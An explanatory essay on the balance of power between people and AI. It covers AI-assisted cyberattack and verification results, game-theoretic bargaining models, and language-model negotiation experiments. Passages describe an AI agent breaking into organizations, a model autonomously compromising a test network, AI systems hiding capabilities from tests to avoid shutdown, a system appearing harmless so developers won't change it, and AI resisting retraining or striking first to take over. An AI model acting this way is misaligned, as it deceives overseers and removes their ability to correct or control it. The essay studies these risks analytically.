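Barak and Edelman say that the risk of losing control of AI should be judged as a contest between an AI with its own long-term goals and people equipped with AI tools, whereas stories about it usually set people against machines. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If AI's main advantage is in work that people can check within days or weeks, both firms have nearly all of that advantage. The AI-run firm gains only whatever AI adds to long-range strategy, which Barak and Edelman expect to be little.

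Understanding AI makes the same point with chess. Anyone facing a chess program can get about an even chance by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. The article argues that the important question is therefore whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best AI. It predicts a modest gap, because rival companies have usually caught up within months.

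People can use this defense only if their tools don't work against them. Barak and Edelman argue that training a system on short tasks doesn't encourage it to develop long-term schemes. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word of human writing. When it writes a long passage, it could make its text easier to predict by repeating "blah" forever. The first few repetitions would be bad predictions, but the rest would be nearly perfect. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

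A common reply is that a long-term goal might arise by accident during training. A system with such a goal could do well on every short task to give its developers no reason to change it, and it would look like a harmless tool. Even a system without long-term goals can take things that don't belong to it. The OpenAI agent that broke into four organizations was working on a single task that lasted days.

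It is also unclear how much the people contribute. In the Kickstarter study, teams that combined human and AI forecasts did no better than the best model alone. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system was less accurate than a prediction market, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone. The difference may be that the market traders had information the AI lacked, whereas the Kickstarter managers had only the same information as the models. A factory manager can improve an AI's plan with information the AI lacks, such as news that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, but without it will mostly slow the AI down.

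### Breaking into a network and proving software safe

Computer security is the hardest test of these arguments, because AI has recently become very good at both attack and defense. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

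Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such work. The results show that AI can get through a well-built static defense faster than the experts who built it expected, but not how it would do against defenders who noticed it on the first evening and changed the network overnight.

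Barak and Edelman suggested in 2022 that people with AI tools might prevent such attacks by greatly expanding formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program can't fail in certain ways. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 widely available software libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, and that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

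Nobody has to read those lines or trust the AI that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof-checking program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. People can therefore use a tool much more intelligent than they are without relying on its honesty, as long as they have correctly stated what it should prove.

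A proof also protects against attacks that training on examples can miss, because it covers every permitted input, including those no one has thought of. If a program provably can't crash on any input up to a certain size, even a much more intelligent attacker can't find an input within that limit that crashes it. KataGo's developers, by contrast, kept adding positions with vulnerable loops to its training, and new attackers kept finding loops they hadn't included.

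The guarantee holds only under its assumptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proofs apply to 239 ways of running the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of the computer. They don't cover the rest of a company's software, or an employee who gives away a password. An attacker needs only one gap, so the defenders have to find and close all of them. An electricity company that wants this protection also has to verify or replace its software before anyone attacks, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day.

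## Bargaining, threats and the cost of fighting

A side that could win a fight may still do better by making a deal, because fighting takes time and money and can ruin what both sides want. An attacker who could break into a company's network, for example, might gain more by bargaining with the company, and most lawsuits end in a settlement. The side that would have won the fight usually gets better terms, but the other side gets something too.

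### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard model of bargaining under the threat of war. Two players can have $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either one can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

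More generally, let the disputed resource be worth 1. Side A would win a fight with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*. A can expect *p* − *c* from a fight and B can expect 1 − *p* − *d*. Both sides therefore do better with a deal than with a fight whenever

*p* − *c* < A's share < *p* + *d*

These splits make up the bargaining range. Its width is *c* + *d*, the total cost of fighting, so a range exists whenever fighting costs anything.

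| A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | A's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 1 |

In the second row, A would win four out of five fights and gets between 70% and 90% of the resource without fighting. Greater intelligence can raise *p*, which moves the whole range in A's favor. A contest success function might supply the value of *p*. B can also gain by making a fight more damaging to A. In the third row, B is as likely to lose a fight as in the second, but it might get half of the resource.

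Skill at bargaining determines where in the range the split falls. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, A will ask for almost 0.9. If B makes the offer, A will get little more than 0.7.

The model assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the resource. Some things are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, and the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take it. Fearon doubts that such difficulty explains many wars, because the sides can usually add money to the deal or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among their families.

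The last row of the table is more worrying, because a side that is almost sure to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting has little reason to leave its opponent more than 2%. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* therefore applies the model only to AI systems with roughly human-level power. A far more powerful system would not have to consider what humans could do in response.

### When the sides misjudge each other

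If a deal is always available, something must stop the sides from reaching it. One obstacle is that they may disagree about who would win. Suppose fighting costs each side 0.1, A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and B thinks its own chance is 50%. A won't accept less than 0.7 and B won't accept less than 0.4, which adds up to more than there is. A deal is possible only if

(A's estimate of its own chance) + (B's estimate of its own chance) − 1 < *c* + *d*

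The left side measures the opponents' combined overconfidence. The less damage a war would do to them, the less overconfident they can be and still avoid fighting, and when the damage would be small, even slight overconfidence can lead to war.

Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better information about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan might have got a compromise if Russia had known what Japan knew. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

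Asking the other side whether it is ready to fight doesn't help, because both sides want a good deal as well as peace. If A demanded less whenever B claimed to be ready to fight, B would always claim it, so A learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, and the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A side can make its warning more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing its army, but that may itself bring on the war.

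War can also start when both sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 1. Fighting would cost A 0.1, but A doesn't know whether it would cost B 0.1 or 0.4, which are equally likely. If A asks for just under 0.6, B accepts either way. If A asks for just under 0.9, B accepts only if its costs are high. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. The larger demand is worth about (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 on average, so A does better by making it, despite the 50% risk of war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

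Goldstein expects misjudgments to be especially likely between people and AI systems. No one knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there are no earlier wars between the two to consult. AI systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in which developers tested them. Leaders who think of AI as an obedient tool may put their own chance of winning at 100% and so see no reason to bargain.

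Intelligence on one side doesn't settle a disagreement about who would win. An AI system might know its chances precisely, but it would still have to convince people who believed something else, and it might prefer not to. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers what happens if people would shut down any system they knew to be highly capable. If being allowed to continue is worth 100 to such a system, and tests catch 30% of attempts to hide ability, then hiding has an expected benefit of 70, and the system gains by hiding whenever the drawbacks are smaller than that. This applies to well-meaning systems too if they value continuing. As long as highly capable systems aren't too common, they all hide what they can do, and the tests stop working in the cases where people need them.

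### Promises that a growing power can't make

The other obstacle arises even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose people and an AI system share a resource worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A fight now would decide who holds it in both years, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. The system has a 30% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance next year.

People can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting now. If they wait, the system will be able to demand 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 next year, which is the whole resource. Even if it gave them the whole resource this year, they would end up with only 1, so they do better by fighting. Yet both sides would prefer to fighting a deal in which the system took 0.3 each year. People would get 1.4, and the system would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it can expect from a fight now. The deal fails because of a commitment problem,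 since the system can't credibly promise to take only 0.3 next year, when it could take everything.

Fearon's own version has no final year. The declining side attacks if

δ × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *d* × (1 − δ)²

- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning this year and in every later year.
- δ is how much the sides value next year compared with this year.
- *d* is what fighting would cost the declining side, measured in years' worth of the resource.

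If the discount factor δ is 0.9 and fighting costs a year's worth of the resource, a rise in one side's chance of winning from 30% to 35% is enough to cause a war, because a year of generous concessions can't make up for the other side's permanent loss. As Fearon points out, the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

A slower rise in power is less dangerous, because the rising side can make new concessions each year. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of bargaining breakdown to large, rapid shifts in power. Goldstein thinks AI could bring such shifts, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI. An AI system might also foresee that people would attack early, and strike first.

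A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose A would win 90% of the time if it attacked first and 60% if B did, with costs of 0.1 each. A deal would have to give A at least 0.8 to keep it from attacking, but at most 0.7 to keep B from attacking. No split meets both conditions, although both sides would prefer many splits to a war in which neither could surprise the other. Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been this large between countries. It may be larger in computer security, where an attacker could disable the defender's systems in one night.

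Some disputes are about power itself. People might want an off switch for an AI system, and the system might want permission to improve itself. Goldstein notes that a compromise allowing a little self-improvement also lets power shift a little, which changes the terms of the next negotiation.

Once fighting starts, the sides may find it hard to limit. Human armies often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI system may have no civilians or territory, and its data centers may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if AI systems attacked that city. Goldstein also proposes better tests of what AI systems can do and a cap on how fast their abilities grow. A cap addresses the commitment problem most directly,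 since a system that isn't getting stronger has less reason to break its promises, but it would have to bind every developer that could build a stronger system.

### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes getting around the commitment problem by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and a capable system will have an incentive to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the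 AI system.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that exchanges computing time for a new vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by a surprise attack.

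The result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but at some discount rates no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than a side gets by attacking. This may not matter much in practice if the sides trade thousands of times a day, because the discount on each trade will be tiny. A more serious difficulty is that mutual attack is still stable, since a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contracts give both sides a reason to keep the peace if they trust each other to do so, but contracts don't create that trust.

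Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each side had something the other wanted, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer.

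They think people may have something to offer for a long time, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, faster than any accountant. But she would lose $500 in fees by doing so, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI system that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers if it had more valuable uses for its limited chips and energy.

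### Would a stronger AI leave people anything?

Salib and Goldstein set aside systems so powerful that people pose no threat to them. Two economic models from 2026 cover such systems, and their conclusions are very different.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips and wants zinc that people own. It is too strong for anyone to punish, and people can't escape it. It can take everything at once, but people who have lost everything will produce much less zinc afterward. Or it can take part of their output every year, like a ruler who collects taxes. Taxing is better for the superintelligence if

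δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* is what it gets in each year after that, *T* is the yearly tax, and δ is again the value of next year relative to this one. For example, suppose it could seize 100 units of zinc now and 10 a year from then on, or collect 60 every year. It will choose the tax if δ is at least 40/90, or about 0.44. With a δ of 0.9, the tax is worth 600 units in total and seizure only 190.

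Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more. People do better if they can move to a rival superintelligence's territory, because each superintelligence then has to limit what it takes. If a superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, and it may pay them in advance to produce more. The proposal to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could backfire, because an impatient system takes everything.

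Mohseni asks whether people would be at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, an AI system that doesn't care about people gives them resources only because it needs something from them. If it could produce a fraction θ of its output without their help, it will give them at most 1 − θ of all resources. Suppose people need 20% of resources to live as well as they did before, and that this is also enough to keep them working. If the system could produce 70% as much without them, it would be willing to give them as much as 30%, so a deal that leaves them no worse off is possible. If it could produce 90% as much, it would give them at most 10%, and no such deal exists.

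People may also be able to threaten the system with losses if bargaining fails. If they could destroy 15% of its potential output, the most it would concede in the second case would rise from 10% to 25%, which is enough. But the threat may weaken as the system grows, because shutting down a power station might cut off most of a small system's electricity but very little of a much larger one's. Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it, because a system that bargains well will offer only what it takes to keep them working.

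The two models differ on whether people's output stays worth having. Thompson's superintelligence taxes people because making zinc itself would divert computing power from more valuable uses, which is the argument from comparative advantage. Mohseni assumes that greater capability eventually makes AI independent of people. In Thompson's formula, if the superintelligence could use robots to get 70 units a year from the land it seized, instead of 10, seizure would beat a tax of 60 every year, however patient it was. People could then no longer deter it by threatening to stop work.

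Mohseni also explains why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people can support themselves. They can always add something to the AI's output, but what they add has to be worth more than the resources they need to live on. Horses can still pull carts, but the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Mohseni doesn't prove that AI will become independent, and new work for people might keep appearing. An AI with modest needs might also leave people with what they had before, but one that wanted ever more land and energy would bid for theirs.

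The models also measure success differently, so both could be right for a time. An AI system that still needed people might tax them for decades. This would avoid Thompson's catastrophe but leave people poorer than they were before AI existed. Mohseni concludes that people should secure binding commitments while AI systems still depend on people, since any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

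### Chicken, and how information can hurt

Greater ability can be a handicap in bargaining. In the two-year example, the AI system's growing strength gave people a reason to attack, which left the system with 0.5 instead of the 0.6 it would have got from a deal. Better information can also do harm, as shown by the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or keep going, and a crash is the worst result for both. Salib and Goldstein mention that this game could also describe relations between people and AI.

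| | B swerves | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A keeps going** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |

In the game of chicken, each driver wants to keep going if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other won't. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other one has to. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side can gain in bargaining by losing the ability to back down. A union negotiator whose members have forbidden any deal below a certain wage may get more than one who is free to compromise.

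Schelling also pointed out that a threat works only if it reaches its target. Blackmailers can't extract money from someone they can't reach, and have no reason to try if they know this in advance. A person who never opens the mail may therefore be safer from blackmail than one who reads every letter.

The table shows how better information can lower a player's payoff. If neither driver can see what the other has decided, and they have no way to agree on who should swerve, the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each keeps going 60% of the time and gets 3.2 on average. Now suppose B can see A's decision before making its own, and A knows this. A will keep going, because B will see it and swerve. B's payoff falls from 3.2 to 2, and A's rises to 8.

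B couldn't lose this way if nobody else were involved, since a person deciding alone can always ignore unwelcome information. B is harmed because A knows that B has the information and will act on it. An extremely intelligent B that could predict A's decision from A's character would be in the same position, and a stubborn driver of very limited intelligence who never swerves would get 8 against B every time.

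In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, extra information never lowers the result a player can guarantee. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each search one of two places for treasure. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets all of it, and otherwise each gets half. If neither knows where the treasure is, each gets half on average. A player who alone knows gets three-quarters on average, and if both know, each gets half. Information is harmful in Chicken because both drivers want to avoid the crash, and a driver who reliably avoids it is easy to exploit. Go programs provide no evidence about this weakness, because Go has no outcome that both players want to avoid.

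### Whether a cleverer agent can commit better

An intelligent agent might foresee that a rival could gain by committing to a high demand early. It could then commit first itself, or avoid learning what the rival has committed to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that advanced AI systems may be able to make commitments that people can't. One system might retrain itself to follow a certain policy and let another inspect the result. It could also make its commitments conditional. In the paper's example, an AI called Alice demands everything if she can prove that her rival's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Alice can also block herself from learning of the rival's commitments, so that the rival gains nothing by making a high demand early.

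A capable agent may be able to choose between stubbornness and flexibility, whereas a stubborn one can't become flexible when stubbornness is a mistake. This is a good reason to think greater intelligence would help on balance. It doesn't remove the danger of a fight, because the rival may also choose to be stubborn. If Alice has bound herself to take at least 50% and her rival has already bound himself to take at least 70%, they will fight, even though each acted sensibly given what they knew. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the two systems will guess each other's commitments correctly.

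DiGiovanni's model is about AI systems that bargain with each other, and they may be much better at checking each other's commitments than people are. A commitment sways the other side only if they can see that it is real. If an AI system told a government that it had made itself unable to back down, officials who couldn't read its inner workings might refuse to give in. They might trust it less because it is clever, since it could have left itself a way out. People can also bind themselves, through laws, alliances and public promises that a leader couldn't break without losing the next election. For example, if a law requires a regulator to shut down any AI system that copies itself without permission, the regulator can't negotiate over whether to do so.

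Fearon's bargaining range limits how much a side can gain from commitment. In the two-year example, people who waited would get nothing next year, because the AI system could demand everything. If they could commit to fighting unless they got almost 0.2, the system would agree, since it could expect only 0.8 from a fight. If they held out for 0.5, it would fight. Commitment can move a deal from one end of the range to the other, but the range is only as wide as the total cost of fighting. Commitment therefore helps most when a fight would be disastrous for both sides, and least when people face an opponent that could defeat them with few losses.

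## What happens when stronger and weaker language models negotiate

Where a deal falls within the bargaining range depends partly on how well each side negotiates. If a seller would accept $30 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $70, a skilled negotiator can gain up to $40. Several research groups have measured how much this skill is worth by having stronger and weaker language models bargain with each other.

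### Anthropic's market for its employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company set up in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Each person then had an AI agent that followed those instructions and traded for them in the office's messaging system with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone. Afterward, people brought in the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

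Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees didn't know that the models differed, or which market would decide who got what. One of the all-Opus markets did, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

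In the mixed markets, people with Opus closed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Opus also got better prices. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, and estimated that Opus sold a given item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each difference was around a fifth of the median or an eighth of the mean. Some differences were much larger, as when the same person bought the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

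People with the weaker model don't seem to have noticed. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the set of deals Opus made and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

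Because models were assigned at random, Opus's extra deals are unlikely to be due to better belongings or more generous owners. The price estimates are less reliable, since they cover only completed sales and the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic points out that they may overstate the effect on prices if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Finding them is also a useful skill, but it is different from negotiating a better price with a given opponent.

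The experiment also can't show which of the many differences between the two models mattered, or what would happen if the traders were enemies. They were colleagues who had volunteered, the stakes were low, and an agent could always turn down a bad offer. Not all of Opus's gains came at someone else's expense. A higher price takes money from the buyer, but an extra sale can benefit both sides. Some of Opus's sales, however, may have replaced ones a Haiku agent would have made.

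### Larger models and better prices

Opus and Haiku may differ in training as well as size. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested size more directly with six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models bargained over real cars, electronics and houses. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knew its budget. Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators in the study.

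The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When the weakest model in the main experiment, GPT-3.5, was selling, the choice of buyer changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, the choice of seller changed it by up to 14.9 points. This may be partly because the seller knew the wholesale cost and so could tell how low the price might go.

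Having more resources sometimes made an agent bargain worse. Buyers with large budgets settled too readily, although they were told to get the lowest possible price, while buyers with smaller budgets got larger discounts on the same products. Schelling's union negotiator, whose members have forbidden a low wage, also gains from a limit, but he gains because the employer knows about it. These buyers were told not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, and they seem simply to have tried harder when they had less to spend.

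When two models bargain, one may do well only because the other is weak. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 13 models against the same simulated opponents, whose offers followed fixed rules. Each model negotiated 1,800 times. The table shows the average share of the bargaining range that some of the models won when a deal was possible. Failed negotiations count as zero.

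| Negotiator | Share won |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% |
| Simple rule: with each offer, move 30% of the way to your limit | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% |

The oldest and weakest model did much worse than the others, mainly because it failed to close nearly half of the possible deals. It even lost to a simple arithmetic rule. Among the recent models, general ability didn't predict negotiating results well. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the version it replaced, and Gemma, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did better than GPT-5.5.

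### Why patience gives a side bargaining power

All of these comparisons concern skill. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) also varied how well each side could withstand delay, so the effect of negotiating skill can be compared with the effect of a better position. In their experiment, a manufacturer sells a product to a shop. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells to the public for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high or low. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and if they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

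The discount factor δ measures patience in this setup, and it applies to each round of delay instead of each year. If a deal comes one round later, a $1,000 profit is worth $900 to a side with a δ of 0.9 but only $400 to a side with a δ of 0.4. The second side is like a factory that will soon run out of parts and have to stop its assembly line. Each side knows both discount factors.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 why the more patient side should get more. In a simple version with no hidden information and no limit on the number of rounds, two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side only as much as waiting for the next round would be worth to it. If both sides reason this way, they agree immediately, and

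First proposer's share = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁ × δ₂)

where δ₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's. Suppose they are splitting $100. If a side with a δ of 0.9 makes the first offer to a side with a δ of 0.4, it keeps 0.6/0.64, or about $94, and offers $6. The impatient side could refuse and make the next offer itself, which would get it about $16. But after a round's delay, $16 is worth only about $6 to it, so it may as well accept now. Even if the impatient side goes first, the patient one gets $84. Neither needs to be more intelligent than the other for this to happen.

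The language models followed the same pattern, though less strongly. When leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with each other, the buyer got about 81% of the joint profit if it was the patient side and 46% if the seller was. Liang and Xu calculate that the buyer's shares would be 91% and 13% if both players were ideally rational.

To measure the effect of capability, they matched GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's average share of the joint profit.

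| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Moving the stronger model from the seller's side to the buyer's raises the buyer's share by about 17 points, from 35.2% to 52.3%. In the same negotiations, making the buyer the more patient side instead of the seller raises the buyer's share by roughly 40 points, from about 26% to about 67%. Upgrading only one side's model has a smaller effect. Switching the buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 adds about 10 points to its share against the weaker seller but fewer than 3 against the stronger one.

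A patient side with the weaker model could therefore be better off than an impatient side with the stronger one. In these negotiations, buyers who were more patient than the seller did about 25 points better than the average buyer. If the effects add up, a patient buyer using GPT-5-mini would get around 60% from an impatient seller using GPT-5.2.

Liang and Xu also give a more lopsided comparison, in which patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how the sides split the profit and capability for 8%. This understates the role of capability because both sides used the same model in those negotiations, so neither could be the better negotiator. The four factors they examined also explained only about 15% of the total variation. The mixed pairs are a better guide, though even the ratio of 35 to 17 depends on the gaps in patience and capability they chose. A side that loses 60%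 of its profit with every round of delay is in a very weak position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini are fairly similar.

Capability and patience aren't entirely separate either. Negotiations lasted 2.5 rounds on average when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini and 2.0 when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, so part of the stronger model's advantage as a seller may have come from holding out longer. An owner can also instruct an agent to be more patient than the owner really is. When each round of delay actually cost the seller 30% of its profit, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions put the cost at 10%. But the experiment also gave the buyer that false figure as fact. A real seller would have to convince the buyer that it was in no hurry, the same difficulty Fearon's governments had when they claimed to be ready for war.

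A very weak model can do its owner more harm than a poor position would. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, although their instructions forbade it. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest models never did when they bargained with copies of themselves. Above that level, capability no longer reliably predicted which model would win the larger share. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept 27% of the profit when it sold to the leading models of the other two companies, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48%. Gemini opened by claiming more than 80% of the profit, whereas Qwen3-Max mostly responded to offers by adding a margin to its costs.

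### Leverage that models don't use

An agent gains little from a strong position if it bargains as though its position were weak. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The buyer could pay at most $235,000, and the seller would accept no less than $225,000. In an earlier experiment with the same house, people typically settled on $230,000, halfway between the limits.

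They then changed the sides' circumstances but not their limits. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak one had to sell during a recession. A strong buyer had other houses to choose from, while a weak one had young children, a cramped apartment and no alternative. The table gives the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had details of the house and recent sales nearby.

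| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A good negotiator would sell for more and buy for less from a strong bargaining position than from a weak one. Only GPT-4.1-mini showed any of this pattern, and only as a buyer. Two models reached the same price in all four situations, and o4-mini got almost $9,000 more as a weak seller than as a strong one.

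Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too few to establish this, and the larger Qwen models in Zhu and colleagues' study did get better deals. The models that Liang and Xu tested also responded to differences in patience, though these models were more capable and their instructions gave the cost of delay as a number instead of a story about a growing family. When those models faced each other, the side with less leverage still did much better than it would have against an ideally rational opponent. Bargaining position could matter more if future models learn to use their leverage fully.

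Knowing what the other side wants doesn't always help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a large Qwen model played both buyer and seller in a car sale with ten terms to settle, including price, color and warranty. Sometimes one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller who knew that the buyer cared most about the interior could offer the buyer's preferred interior in exchange for a higher price.

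The model understood the lists, and by the middle of the negotiation its written reasoning usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly. But when only the seller had this information, the buyer benefited. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal), the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. With 100 negotiations in each condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. The seller tended to use the list to please the buyer, and gave up its preferred interior or type of car without getting a noticeably higher price.

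The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much price mattered to each side. Deals were no more efficient when the model had to state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, all 13 models did worse on average when the opponent's messages contained useful hints about its attitude. They conceded too much to friendly opponents and reacted badly to pressure.

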